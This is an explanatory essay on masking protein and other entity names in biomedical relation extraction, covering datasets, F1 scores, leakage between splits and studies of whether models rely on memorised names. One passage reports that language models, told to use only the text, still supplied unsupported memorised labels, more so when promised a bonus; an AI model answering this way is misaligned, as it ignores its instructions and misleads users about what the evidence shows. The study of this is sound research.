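# Masking entity names in relation extraction: does it make language models rely less on memorised names?

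## Relation extraction, protein names and how masking works

Relation extraction is the task of deciding which relation, if any, a text states between two named things, called entities, such as proteins, drugs, people or companies. In biology, the most studied version concerns proteins. A program reads a sentence from a research paper and decides whether the sentence reports an interaction between two proteins, for instance that one binds, activates or inhibits the other. Many researchers first mask the proteins' names, which means replacing them with placeholders such as PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2. One motive is the worry that a language model trained on millions of biology abstracts may have already learned that two proteins interact, and that its answer may then depend on that knowledge more than on the sentence.

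Interactions between proteins underlie metabolism and signalling in the cell, and a protein's known partners give biologists a clue to its function when nobody has studied it directly. Curators collect interactions in databases, but they do much of this by hand and cannot keep up with the papers. Erkan, Özgür and Radev (2007), in *Semi-Supervised Classification for Extracting Protein Interaction Sentences using Dependency Parsing*, judged that most of the information was still in the text of articles. Tikk, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Kernel Methods to Extract Protein–Protein Interactions from Literature*, add that large screens produce tables that a database can import quickly, but with many false positives. Smaller experiments give more reliable results, but authors had only just begun to submit results to databases regularly, so older findings had to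 be extracted from the text of papers.

### One sentence, three pairs

*Using shallow linguistic features for relation extraction in bio-medical texts* (Ebadat, Claveau and Sébillot, 2011) includes a sentence about the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* that begins "GerE stimulates cotD transcription and inhibits cotA transcription". GerE is a protein and cotD and cotA are genes, but the example treats all three as proteins. Work on protein interactions usually puts gene and protein names in one class.

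A candidate pair is two entities that the program has to classify as interacting or not. A sentence that names GerE, cotD and cotA has three candidate pairs. GerE interacts with both cotD and cotA, but cotD and cotA only appear in the same sentence. In general, n names give n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each name can pair with n−1 others and this counts every pair twice. Four names give six pairs, and ten give 45. Pyysalo, Airola and colleagues (2008), in *Comparative analysis of five protein-protein interaction corpora*, expect the number of interactions to grow more slowly, at most in proportion to the number of names, so most pairs in a sentence with many proteins do not interact.

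A program that judges one pair of proteins at a time needs that pair marked in its input. The usual solution is to copy the sentence once per pair and change the labels in each copy. For its BERT models, *Evaluating GPT and BERT models for protein–protein interaction identification in biomedical text* (Rehana, Çam and colleagues, 2024) replaces the names of the candidate pair with PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2, and every other protein name with PROTEIN.

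| Candidate pair | Masked copy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GerE, cotD | PROTEIN1 stimulates PROTEIN2 transcription and inhibits PROTEIN transcription | Yes |
| GerE, cotA | PROTEIN1 stimulates PROTEIN transcription and inhibits PROTEIN2 transcription | Yes |
| cotD, cotA | PROTEIN stimulates PROTEIN1 transcription and inhibits PROTEIN2 transcription | No |

Apart from the labels the three copies are identical, and the position of the labels alone decides the answer. This creates a trap for anyone who splits the data into a training part and a test part. If one copy lands in each, the program meets a test sentence it has already trained on. Tikk and colleagues call this a clear case of information leakage and keep all sentences from one document on the same side of the split. (Names that overlap, such as the two proteins inside "Arp2/3", need further rules.)

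### Judging a pair and listing pairs

Two easily confused tasks are both called relation extraction. Airola, Pyysalo and colleagues (2008), in *All-paths graph kernel for protein-protein interaction extraction*, define theirs as deciding whether the two proteins in each candidate pair in a sentence interact. This is classification, since the program receives the pair and returns yes or no.

The other task is to list every interacting pair in the sentence. INRAE's *Information extraction task*, the instructions for a 2005 competition hosted by the French agricultural research institute, requires the agent and target of every gene interaction in each sentence. An answer counts as wrong if the roles are swapped or only one name is correct. For the GerE sentence, classification involves three yes-or-no questions, while listing involves one open question whose correct answer is two pairs.

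Listing leaves more room for error than classifying pairs, because the program has to find the protein names as well as relate them (the competition supplied a dictionary to help). It can miss a protein or return a word that is not one. Masking suits classification because the numbered placeholders mark the pair to classify. In a listing task, the placeholders reveal part of the answer's form. This difference matters for Rehana and colleagues' comparison, because their GPT prompts for ordinary sentences asked for a list, while their BERT models classified pairs.

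### What a model can remember

Google's BERT, released in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT models both begin with pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of unlabelled text. Su and Vijay-Shanker (2022) describe BERT's training exercise in *Investigation of improving the pre-training and fine-tuning of BERT model*. Software replaces a random portion of the words with a special mask symbol, and the model has to predict the hidden words. PubMedBERT, a biomedical version, trains on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, with 15 per cent of the words masked.

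Models trained in this way are called "masked language models", but hiding words in pretraining has little in common with masking protein names. In pretraining, the model learns by predicting the hidden word, whereas researchers who replace GerE with PROTEIN1 want the name to stay hidden. The two practices may even work against each other, because a model can learn that GerE belongs before "stimulates cotD transcription" by filling that gap in pretraining. Rehana and colleagues use "masked" in both senses when they explain that GPT models, which they tested on masked sentences, are not masked language models.

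A pretrained model can be applied to a task in two ways, fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, here sentences with a marked pair and the right answer, and adjusts its internal parameters to fit them. Researchers normally use BERT this way. Prompting gives the model instructions in ordinary English without changing its parameters. Rehana and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning them.

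Memorised knowledge is whatever a model learned in training and can recall without being given the text. A prompted model gets it from pretraining, while a fine-tuned model can also get it from the labelled sentences, where the same two proteins may appear a dozen times with the same answer. A model could learn from either source that the answer for GerE and cotD is "yes".

Suppose a paper contained the invented sentence "GerE had no effect on cotD transcription in this mutant". A model relying on the remembered fact would answer that GerE affects cotD transcription, although the sentence reports no effect. Masking the names gives "PROTEIN1 had no effect on PROTEIN2 transcription in this mutant", which leaves the model much less to connect with the remembered fact.

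A model that answers from memory in such a case is using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right label in a dataset but isn't the evidence the task is about. Here the cue is the identity of the two proteins and the evidence is the wording. Shortcuts are hard to catch because they usually work. Scientists mostly report interactions that exist, so a model could label most sentences correctly from either memory or the text, and a high score on ordinary sentences can't show which it used. Even the invented sentence would be an awkward test on some data. INRAE explains that when a competition sentence explicitly stated the absence of an interaction, the annotators still recorded it as interaction information, as in "comK-independent mechanism of hag transcription". A sentence that mentions both proteins without relating them would create a cleaner conflict between memory and text.

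### How masking became routine

Masking is older than any of these models. In 2007, Erkan and colleagues were already renaming the pair PROTX1 and PROTX2, and every other protein PROTX0. Their example was "The results demonstrated that KaiC interacts rhythmically with KaiA, KaiB, and SasA". Its four names form six pairs, so the sentence yields six copies, three of them positive. Their stated aim was to reduce data sparseness, the problem that most protein names occur too rarely for a program to learn much from them, rather than to prevent memorisation.

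Their method shows why this mattered. It compared sentences by the grammatical path between the two proteins, and one of its measures was the cosine similarity

cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖),

where p and q count the terms on each path. Take two papers that both report that one protein "interacts with" another, but about different proteins. Each path has five terms: two names, the verb and two grammatical links. With the names in place the paths share three terms, and the similarity is 3/5. With placeholders they share all five and it rises to 1. Masking let the program treat the same construction as the same construction.

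Airola and colleagues used PROT1, PROT2 and PROT a year later, "to ensure generalization". Tikk and colleagues, who called the step entity blinding, then gave two reasons for it. It shows the classifier where the entities are, and it makes the learned model general, since a classifier should work for any entity in a given context. Both reasons are statements of purpose, not experimental results. The methods they compared learned to recognise interactions from labelled sentences, without the pretraining of a language model, so the only names they could memorise were those in the training set. The argument for generality also applies to BERT and GPT, but the worry about facts absorbed from millions of abstracts was added later.

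The practice continued almost unchanged with BERT models. *BioBERT*, which introduced a biomedical BERT in 2019, replaced names with tags such as @GENE$ and @DISEASE$. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020), the paper that introduced PubMedBERT, used placeholders by default for relation extraction. In 2022, Su and Vijay-Shanker called replacing names a standard pre-processing step. *SciLinker*, a 2025 text-mining system that fine-tuned PubMedBERT on gene-disease links, still does this.

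The reasons for masking still vary between papers. Su and Vijay-Shanker want BERT to recognise the position of the entities, which is the first of Tikk and colleagues' reasons. *Assigning function to protein-protein interactions* (2020) likewise uses PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2 to mark the participants. It leaves the other proteins in the text as database identifiers, so only the pair loses its identity. The PubMedBERT paper masks names to stop a model from "memorizing the entity pairs". *CU-UD* (2021), a system for relations between chemicals and proteins, replaces names to prevent overfitting to entities, in which a model learns patterns about particular names that fail on new ones.

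*CU-UD* also tries inserting a start marker and an end marker around each name, leaving the name in place. Markers and placeholders are both forms of pair marking, since they show the model which two entities are in question, but only placeholders also hide the names. The PubMedBERT paper mentions both as ways to prevent memorisation, which seems to overstate what markers do, since a name between two markers is as easy to memorise as before. A study that compares masked sentences with plain, unmarked ones therefore changes both whether the pair is marked and whether the names are hidden.

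### Scores and three protein datasets

Researchers usually report the effect of masking as a change in F1, which combines two simpler measures. Say a test set holds ten candidate pairs, four of which interact. A model answers yes to five pairs and is right about three of them. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are correct, is 3/5, or 60%. Its recall, the share of real interactions that it finds, is 3/4, or 75%. F1 is their harmonic mean:

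F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 67%.

F1 does not count correct "no" answers, and it can make a poor program look better than it is. A program that answered "yes" to all ten pairs without reading the text would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 40% and an F1 of 57%.

Much of the evidence on masked protein names comes from three small datasets. The last column gives the F1 that Pyysalo and colleagues measured for a program that labels every pair an interaction.

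| Dataset | Sentences | Interacting pairs | Non-interacting pairs | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 77 | 164 | 166 | 66% |
| IEPA | 486 | 335 | 482 | 58% |
| HPRD50 | 145 | 163 | 270 | 55% |

LLL (Learning Language in Logic) comes from the 2005 competition and covers gene interactions in *Bacillus subtilis*. INRAE counts 80 sentences in the original training set, but the converted version in common use has 77. Every sentence contains at least one interaction, and nearly half of all pairs interact, so an F1 of 70% on LLL is only slightly better than the score from labelling every pair as interacting.

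IEPA (Interaction Extraction Performance Assessment) draws on about 300 abstracts. According to *A realistic assessment of methods for extracting gene/protein interactions from free text*, the corpus's creators found them with ten queries, each for a specific pair of chemicals, so "protein" is a loose label for the entities that placeholders mask in IEPA. Pyysalo and colleagues report that the annotation is based on a list of only 16 names, compared with 116 for LLL. The same few pairs must therefore recur across hundreds of sentences, and splitting the corpus by document doesn't prevent the same names from appearing in both training and test data. This gives a fine-tuned classifier many chances to learn names, if doing so improves its predictions.

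HPRD50 consists of 50 abstracts connected with the Human Protein Reference Database. A name-recognition program identified the human genes and proteins in them, so any name it missed would stay visible after masking.

IEPA, HPRD50 and LLL are small enough for chance to affect the results. Airola and colleagues tested their method by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing each dataset into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The standard deviation of F1 across the ten parts was 7.0 percentage points on IEPA, 11.4 on HPRD50 and 17.8 on LLL, where each part contains about 33 pairs. Averaging over the parts gives a more stable score, but a gain of two or three points on LLL alone is weak evidence that masking had any effect.

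## The case for masking: hidden names leave only the sentence to go on

Researchers who mask names rarely argue for it at length. Rehana and colleagues hid protein names from GPT to rule out data leakage through the names. *Drug target assessments* (2025), which uses BERT models to classify the effects of acting on a drug target, describes masking as "forcing a model to focus more on the semantic context". *Biomedical Relation Extraction Using Dependency Graph and Decoder-Enhanced Transformer Model* (2023) makes the milder claim that masking encourages a model to focus on context, and so helps with names it has never met. Spelled out, the argument behind these remarks runs as follows:

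1. The right label for a candidate pair depends on what the text states about that pair.
2. Names predict the label by another route, because the same names recur with the same labels in the training data and because a pretrained model has memorised facts about them.
3. A model that cannot see a name cannot use it.
4. So a model that receives masked text must use the context.

The evidence for the three premises is a good deal better than the evidence for the conclusion.

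### The text should decide the label

Wang and Song (2026) defend the first premise in detail in *When the Text Is Silent*, which examines researchers' use of language models instead of people to label texts. They count a label as valid only if the text supports it. In their example, a text names a famous actor but doesn't say what the person does for a living. If a model fills in "actor", they call the label "factually correct but methodologically invalid".

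Answering from memory is a problem for biologists who build databases, because they need to know which paper supports which interaction. It may matter less to someone who just wants a list of true interactions. If ten papers mention GerE and cotD together but only one reports an experiment on the two, a model answering from memory would mark all ten as reports of the interaction, and the database would list ten pieces of evidence instead of one. Such a model would also do worst on new discoveries, which it could not have memorised and which are a large part of why people mine new papers. No experiment can establish that relation extraction should rely on the text, since that is a premise about the purpose of the task, but it seems hard to reject for anyone who wants more than a test of what a model remembers about proteins.

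### Names that give the answer away in training data

The best-known evidence for the part of the second premise about training data comes from Han, Gao and colleagues (2020). *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* compared ordinary sentences, masked sentences and bare pairs of names on four general-domain datasets. The names alone beat the masked sentences on two of the four. On one of these, Wiki80, which has 80 kinds of relation, BERT reached 76.3% accuracy from names and 73.4% from masked text.

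Later that year, several of the same researchers published *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which separated a name's identity from its type information, meaning the kind of thing the entity is. Its main dataset was TACRED, which has 106,264 examples. Each example is a text with two marked entities and one of 42 labels, such as "state of birth" or "no relation". Almost 80% of the examples are labelled "no relation".

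They tested a convolutional neural network (CNN), BERT and "matching the blanks" (MTB). The CNN is an older design without BERT's pretraining. MTB is a BERT model with extra pretraining, in which it judges whether two sentences mention the same pair of entities while some of the names are blanked out. They gave each model five versions of the input. The table shows each version of a short sentence from the paper, along with the models' median F1 scores on TACRED over five runs.

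| Input | Example | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context with names | SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | 54.7% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Context with types | ORGANIZATION was founded by PERSON | 59.1% | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| Context only | SUBJECT was founded by OBJECT | 44.1% | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| Names only | SpaceX, Elon Musk | 43.4% | 46.6% | 43.3% |
| Types only | ORGANIZATION, PERSON | 29.5% | 27.7% | 30.4% |

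A model that receives no sentence can't be extracting a relation from one, so BERT's 46.6% from names alone measures how far the dataset gives away its own answers. Types alone gave 27.7%, which leaves about 19 points for the particular names. Memorised facts probably explain little of this. The CNN did as well from names as MTB did, without a language model's pretraining to draw on, so the labelled examples look like the main source. (The CNN did receive type tags as an extra input, which muddies the comparison a little.)

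When the models also saw the context, however, BERT did no worse with types than with names, whereas replacing the names with SUBJECT and OBJECT lowered its score by 11.3 points. Peng and colleagues concluded that most of the useful information in a name is its type. Individual predictions supported this. Of the predictions BERT got right with names, it also got 95.7% right with types. For anyone who masks names, this is the most encouraging result in the paper, because it suggests that a placeholder such as PROTEIN1 can hide which entity is meant but keep its type, with almost no loss in performance. The CNN's score rose by 4.4 points when types replaced names, and the researchers suspect that it had been overfitting to names.

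They also found errors that seem to come from memorised names. In one sentence, a woman "was born in Washington state", and BERT with names labelled Washington as her state of residence, the only label "Washington" had in the training data. In another, Bank of America acquired Countrywide Financial, but BERT predicted "no relation", the only label Bank of America had in training. Both errors disappeared when BERT was given entity types instead of names.

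Peng and colleagues concluded that models need both context and names, with names mattering mainly for the entity types they reveal, and that names in existing datasets also leak shallow cues that inflate scores. Their figures suggest that these cues matter more when training data are scarce. With 703 training examples instead of 68,124, BERT did no better from full sentences (21.1%) than from names alone (22.0%). LLL, IEPA and HPRD50 are about that small, although their task is a yes-or-no question, which needs fewer examples than a choice among 42 labels.

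It is less clear how much of this applies to proteins. The closest dataset in the study is ChemProt, which covers relations between chemicals and proteins. There BERT scored 79.2% with names and 77.7% without them, while MTB did very slightly better without them. Names alone gave 46.3%, but this is a less serious leak than it appears, because BERT scored 36.2% on every version of the input after training on just 49 examples, presumably by giving one answer to everything. The effect is probably small because every ChemProt pair joins a chemical to a protein, so the types can't narrow down the answer. The same is true of pairs of proteins. *Biomedical Relation Extraction Using Dependency Graph and Decoder-Enhanced Transformer Model* also reports that real names beat placeholders on ChemProt, while masking helped somewhat on interactions between drugs. It explains the ChemProt result by saying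 that similar names probably recur in the training and test data. If so, the second premise applies, and the higher score with names is not a good sign.

These experiments are six years old, and later work gives more support to the claim that models rely on memorised names than to the claim that masking fixes the problem. In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) found that the score of LUKE, a stronger model than BERT, fell from 70.8% to 44.4% on TACRED when they swapped the test names for others of the same type. But in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) found that masking lowered scores in every comparison they ran on general, financial and biomedical data, even when the test names were new.

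### Names that call up memorised facts

The other half of the second premise, about memory, needs different evidence, because a score from names alone doesn't show where a model learned them. Wang and Song tested models with the names of 995 famous people. They wrote short texts about an ordinary person and gave that person either a famous name or a control name, such as an invented one. Some texts contradicted the celebrity's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out occupation, age and country. Wang and Song told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" where it gave no evidence.

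Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised between 93% and 99% of the celebrities. When the text contradicted what they had memorised, none of them chose the memorised answer. But when the text did not give the answer, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it gave the same occupation for an invented name. The gap was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopaedia would rarely have revealed a problem. An instruction that promised a bonus for every specific answer raised the rate of such labels by 12.4 points.

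This evidence supports the worry about memory but narrows it. A current model would probably follow a sentence reporting that GerE had no effect on cotD. The riskier case is a sentence that mentions two proteins without relating them, which is common in protein datasets. If memory is interfering, models should wrongly extract interactions from these sentences that are real but not mentioned there. However, only one of the three models showed the effect for facts, and celebrities are much more famous than *Bacillus subtilis* genes.

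Familiar names may affect reasoning as well as recall. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the entities in documents and found that models then answered questions about the documents less accurately, including questions whose correct answer had not changed.

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) is the closest test in biology, although it uses tables instead of sentences. For each of four cancers, a scoring program picked 100 genes as possible drug targets, and a table described each gene by numerical features such as how often it is mutated in that cancer. Cuccarese asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank the best 20 targets using only those features. One prompt gave the real gene names, and the other replaced them with codes such as Gene_088. Each prompt ran in a fresh session so that nothing could carry over.

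On average the two lists shared 84% of their genes, so about three of the 20 differed. The overlap ranged from 75% in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, to 90% in acute myeloid leukaemia and a form of colorectal cancer. The well-known cancer gene KRAS ranked fifth in colorectal cancer under its code and first under its name. In glioblastoma, PTEN, also well known, rose from fifteenth to third, while the more obscure DPP8 fell from third to ninth despite having the strongest convergence signal in that table.

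Claude's explanations are more persuasive than the rankings. When the name was visible, Claude justified ranking KRAS first by "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs against it already work. That fact was not in the table. When the name was hidden, Claude cited only the gene's mutation frequency and other supplied features. This is very direct evidence of memorised knowledge entering an answer, and it supports the second premise.

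The 84% figure is harder to interpret. Each cancer had only one run with names and one without, and language models don't always give the same answer, so some of the changes may be noise. Cuccarese repeated a similar test five times on companies in the S&P 500 index, and the lists with and without names shared 12 to 14 of their 20 entries. Even there, we don't know how much two runs of the same prompt would differ, which would help separate the effect of hiding names from noise.

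The four cancers had only 11 approved drug targets between them, and both versions of the test found them all, so this result can't show whether names help. Cuccarese argues only that comparing the two versions makes the influence of memory visible, not that blinded rankings are better. The aim is auditability, the ability to check whether an answer came from the supplied data.

Ranking genes from a table is also an easier case for masking than reading a sentence. A mutation frequency means the same thing whether its row is labelled KRAS or Gene_088. In a sentence, the name is grammatically part of the evidence, and a reader may need it to understand the surrounding words.

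### Whether a model without names has to read

It is close to true by definition that a model cannot use a name it cannot see, and the experiments support this. In Wang and Song's test, masking reduced the memory-based labels to zero, though it made gender labelling somewhat worse. A one-sentence reminder that the person in the text was not the celebrity also reduced them to zero, so masking is one of several remedies. Masking mainly fails when the context identifies the entity anyway. Cuccarese concedes that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS, which is a problem because the coded table gave almost exactly that figure.

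None of this shows that a masked model must use the context. Hiding a name removes one cue, but the model can still use another cue or guess. The argument also needs the false premise that the meaning of the sentence is the only thing left to go on.

Tikk and colleagues provide a counterexample. They masked the protein names for all nine methods they compared. On LLL, three methods that measure the similarity of sentences' grammatical trees had a recall of 100% and a precision of 55.9%, exactly the figures for a program that labels every pair an interaction. This suggests that the three methods weren't telling one sentence from another, even with the names hidden. Their F1 was still a respectable-looking 70.3%. That is higher than the 66% that Pyysalo and colleagues give for always answering yes, probably because Tikk and colleagues averaged over ten parts of the dataset.

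Masked classifiers can also learn peculiarities of one dataset, such as its share of interacting pairs. Another of the nine methods scored 64.1% on IEPA after training on other parts of IEPA, but 37.6% after training on four other datasets. Because the names were masked, memorising them can't explain the drop.

The same problem appears with BERT, in results that are usually taken to favour masking. Peng and colleagues sampled TACRED sentences that BERT misclassified when the names were masked but classified correctly when they were included. In 42% of these, the masked sentence still expressed the relation clearly. For example, one sentence described an insurer, ALICO, as a unit of American International Group. BERT predicted "no relation" when both names were masked, though a person would see that a unit of SUBJECT is a subsidiary of SUBJECT. In the other 58%, masking had made the sentence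 ambiguous or removed information that a person would also need.

The researchers took the 42% as a sign that BERT with names had been getting such sentences right through shallow cues. That is a fair reading, and it supports the premise that names predict labels. But the 42% is equally strong evidence against the conclusion, because BERT had only the context to use, and it still missed the relation when that context was clear.

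The evidence does support a weaker claim for masking, that a masked model's score doesn't come from seeing the names. This makes BERT's 57.0% on TACRED with both names and types hidden informative, because the wording is the obvious remaining source for most of that score. This claim also fits Cuccarese's use of masking, which is to check a model without promising to improve it.

A bolder reply is to start masking in pretraining, before a model has any names to remember. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced named entities throughout the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184, and trained matching models on the original text for comparison. The models trained on placeholders lost nearly all their ability to recall facts unaided, but they did better when the facts were in the text they were given. On one test of answering questions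 from retrieved passages, the score rose from 35.7% to 44.9%. Hiding random words instead of names brought only marginal gains, which suggests that the improvement came from hiding the names. But these models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and they worked with placeholders throughout training and testing, whereas GPT-4 had already learned the protein names before they were replaced with PROTEIN1.

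## The case for keeping names: they carry meaning the sentence may lack

Researchers who keep names in the input think masking discards evidence. Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, argue that the entity types in most datasets are coarse, so a placeholder such as PERSON or ORGANIZATION can lose meaning that the task needs. They also note that other researchers try to improve relation extraction by giving models facts about entities from databases. They argue that if models should ignore names, there is no reason to expect those facts to help.

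The intuition for keeping names is that people use them to understand what they read. Han and colleagues give the example of JFK International Airport. Anyone can tell from the name that it is an airport, which rules out most of the relations that a person or a company could have. A curator reading about proteins also uses their names to notice when two names refer to the same protein, and to dismiss readings that make no biological sense.

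Curators, however, limit their use of prior knowledge. The guidelines for *CoMAGC*, a collection of annotated sentences about genes and cancer, let annotators use what they know about cancer cells when a sentence compares two different cells of the same cancer type, but another rule tells them not to infer information from prior knowledge. These limits were meant to protect the quality of the labels and reduce disagreement between annotators. Expert practice therefore supports keeping some of what a name brings to mind, but not all of it.

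### Types, domain knowledge and memorised answers

A name can supply type information, general domain knowledge, or the memorised answer to the question put to the model. In the earlier example, "GerE stimulates cotD transcription", the type information is that GerE is a protein. The domain knowledge is that it is a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, and knowing this helps a reader see what "stimulates" means here. The memorised answer is that GerE acts on cotD.

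Only the memorised answer is clearly a shortcut, because it gives the same label regardless of the sentence. Someone who knows only that GerE is a transcription factor still has to read the sentence to find out which genes it affects. But the line between background knowledge and a memorised answer isn't sharp. A biologist who knows that GerE controls spore coat genes, and that cotD is one of them, can nearly work out the answer without reading the sentence.

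Type information is worth more in some datasets than in others. Dai, Karimi and Wan (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Entity Type in Relation Classification*, measure this with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a relation r and a pair of entity types e,

PMI(r, e) = log [ #(r, e) × |D| / ( #(r) × #(e) ) ],

where # counts training examples and |D| is their total number. A value well above zero means that the relation and the types occur together much more often than chance would produce.

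In a dataset of protein pairs, where every example has the same two types, #(e) equals |D| and #(r, e) equals #(r), so the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. A protein's name can therefore help only through more specific knowledge, such as whether the protein is a receptor or an enzyme, or through memory of the answer.

### A sentence that needs domain knowledge

*Drug-Drug Interaction Extraction via Recurrent Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks* contains a good example of a hard case, a sentence about five drugs with numbered codes in place of their names. The first three are enzyme inducers, which make the liver break down other drugs faster. If the candidate pair is the fourth and fifth drugs (DRUG1 and DRUG2 below), the masked sentence would read, with two of the inducers omitted for brevity: "When DRUG0 or other hepatic enzyme inducers have been taken concurrently with DRUG1, lowered DRUG2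 plasma levels have been reported."

The dataset labels DRUG1 and DRUG2 as not interacting, though most readers would conclude that they do, since the level of one fell when patients took the other. Of the ten pairs in the sentence, it labels only three as interactions, the ones that pair an inducer with the fourth drug.

Real names can explain why. Suppose the inducer is phenytoin, the fourth drug is Mexitil and the fifth is mexiletine. Mexitil is a brand name for mexiletine, a heart drug, so DRUG1 and DRUG2 are the same substance and the sentence means that phenytoin lowers its level. This domain knowledge settles how to read the sentence, but the reader still needs the sentence to learn whether phenytoin affects mexiletine.

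The spelling gives a strong hint here, but with proteins it often doesn't. ERK2 and MAPK1, for example, look unrelated but are two names for one enzyme. If they are masked as PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2, a model can't identify them as the same enzyme unless the sentence explains it.

Knowing the names doesn't lead to the right answer for every pair in the example. The dataset's label for phenytoin and the fifth drug is also no, although a reader who knows that Mexitil is mexiletine would answer yes. The annotators apparently attached each interaction to a single mention of the drug, and a reader couldn't infer that convention from knowledge of pharmacology.

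Even researchers who mask names have still used the information in them. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Drug-Drug Interaction Extraction via Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced drug names with placeholders to help their system generalise, but they also used rules to discard candidate pairs that were unlikely to interact. One rule removed pairs in which both drugs had the same name, which requires the original names. Others removed abbreviations, drugs in the same list, and cases where one drug was an example of the other. Together the rules discarded 2,698 of the 4,737 non-interacting pairs in the test set and lost only 7 of the 979 real interactions. They raised the full system's F1 from 67.0% to 69.8%.

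Adding domain knowledge without adding answers is harder. *Biomedical Relation Extraction Using Dependency Graph and Decoder-Enhanced Transformer Model* describes a system by Asada and colleagues that looks up each drug in a network of facts about categories, pathways and molecular structures. The system builds on PubMedBERT and reached 85.4% on drug interactions, compared with 82.4% for PubMedBERT alone. The three-point gain seems to support Zhou and Chen's argument about databases, but some of it could come from looking up the answer, because one of the eight kinds of link in the network is "interact", which may be exactly the relation the system has to predict.

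### When the placeholder includes a type

The main experiments comparing names with placeholders date from 2019 to 2023 and used fine-tuned models that are tiny by current standards. They remain useful because they show how much the results depend on the placeholder's design.

In *REflex*, Chauhan, McDermott and Szolovits (2019) tested masking on three datasets with a convolutional neural network. SemEval 2010 covers relations between ordinary nouns, the DDI 2013 corpus covers drug interactions, and i2b2 2010 covers relations between medical problems, treatments and tests in hospital discharge summaries. In one version of the input, they masked the entities that human annotators had marked. In another, which they call NER blinding, software found and masked the named entities in the sentence. The table gives F1 on the test sets, with the placeholder's form in brackets.

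| Dataset | Original text | Annotated entities masked | Software-recognised entities masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2010 | 81.6% | 72.7% (ENTITY) | 81.6% (types such as PERSON) |
| DDI 2013 | 65.5% | 67.0% (DRUG) | 57.2% (Entity) |
| i2b2 2010 | 59.8% | 68.8% (PROBLEM, TREATMENT or TEST) | 50.4% (Entity) |

Masking lowered scores by 9 points on SemEval and raised them by 9 on the clinical notes. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the difference to the entity types in the placeholders. Fine-grained types help the model, but using a single label for every entity removes information it needs.

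The SemEval loss occurs because masking removes the nouns that distinguish one relation from another. "The engine in the car" describes a part and a whole, while "the wine in the bottle" describes contents and a container, but masking turns both into "the ENTITY in the ENTITY", so no reader could tell them apart. The unchanged score in the last column is weaker evidence for types than it seems, because software that detects people and organisations probably leaves most ordinary nouns unchanged.

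On the clinical notes, the placeholders gave the model entity types that human annotators had supplied and the original text did not state outright. Five of the eight i2b2 relations join a treatment to a problem, two join a test to a problem, and one joins two problems. A model that sees TEST and PROBLEM therefore has only two relations to consider, besides "none". Because masking added this information, the gain is not evidence that names had been misleading the model.

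The fall to 50.4% with untyped placeholders fits the same explanation, but that test also hid more of the text. Dai and colleagues give the example "He received Rx for potassium to help with cramps". With typed placeholders for the candidate pair, it becomes "He received TREATMENT for potassium to help with PROBLEM", which is still clear. If software replaced every medical term with the same word, the result would be "He received Entity for Entity to help with Entity". Some of the drop may therefore come from hiding terms outside the candidate pair, such as potassium.

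Dai and colleagues later tested types and names separately on the same kind of clinical notes, using RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained version of BERT. It scored 80.4% with markers around the names but no types, 80.1% with types in place of the names, and 82.2% with both names and types. The 9-point advantage of typed placeholders had disappeared, presumably because RoBERTa could infer from a name whether it referred to a treatment or a test.

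The drug result is weaker than it looks in the table. When Chauhan and colleagues repeated the test with cross-validation, masking raised the average from 82.2% to 83.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that masking drug names, by then a standard step, was unnecessary. The clinical gain, however, held up under cross-validation.

They also scored the models on whether any relation existed, ignoring which one. This is closer to the usual question about proteins. Masking raised F1 only slightly, from 81.7% to 82.4% on drugs and from 83.2% to 84.4% on clinical notes. If protein pairs behave similarly, a large effect of masking on a yes-or-no task would need an explanation other than lost or added types.

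### Placeholders against markers

A fair test of whether names do harm has to show the model which two entities are the candidate pair, both when their names are masked and when they are visible. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, the PubMedBERT paper, comes close. It compares placeholders, which it calls "dummification", with start and end markers around visible names, and with unmarked text. It also varies whether the classifier uses PubMedBERT's single summary of the whole sentence or its representations of the two entities. Scores are averaged over five runs.

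| Input | ChemProt, from sentence summary | ChemProt, from the two entities | DDI, from sentence summary | DDI, from the two entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 77.2% | 77.2% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Names with markers | 77.7% | 77.2% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Names without markers | 50.5% | 75.5% | 37.0% | 79.4% |

With sentence summaries, placeholders score 27 points higher than unmarked text on ChemProt and 45 points higher on drug interactions. Most of this gap arises because, without markers, the summary doesn't show which two entities the question is about, so a sentence with six candidate pairs looks the same for all six. Using the representations of the two entities instead solves this and shrinks the gap to about 2 points on ChemProt and 3 on drug interactions.

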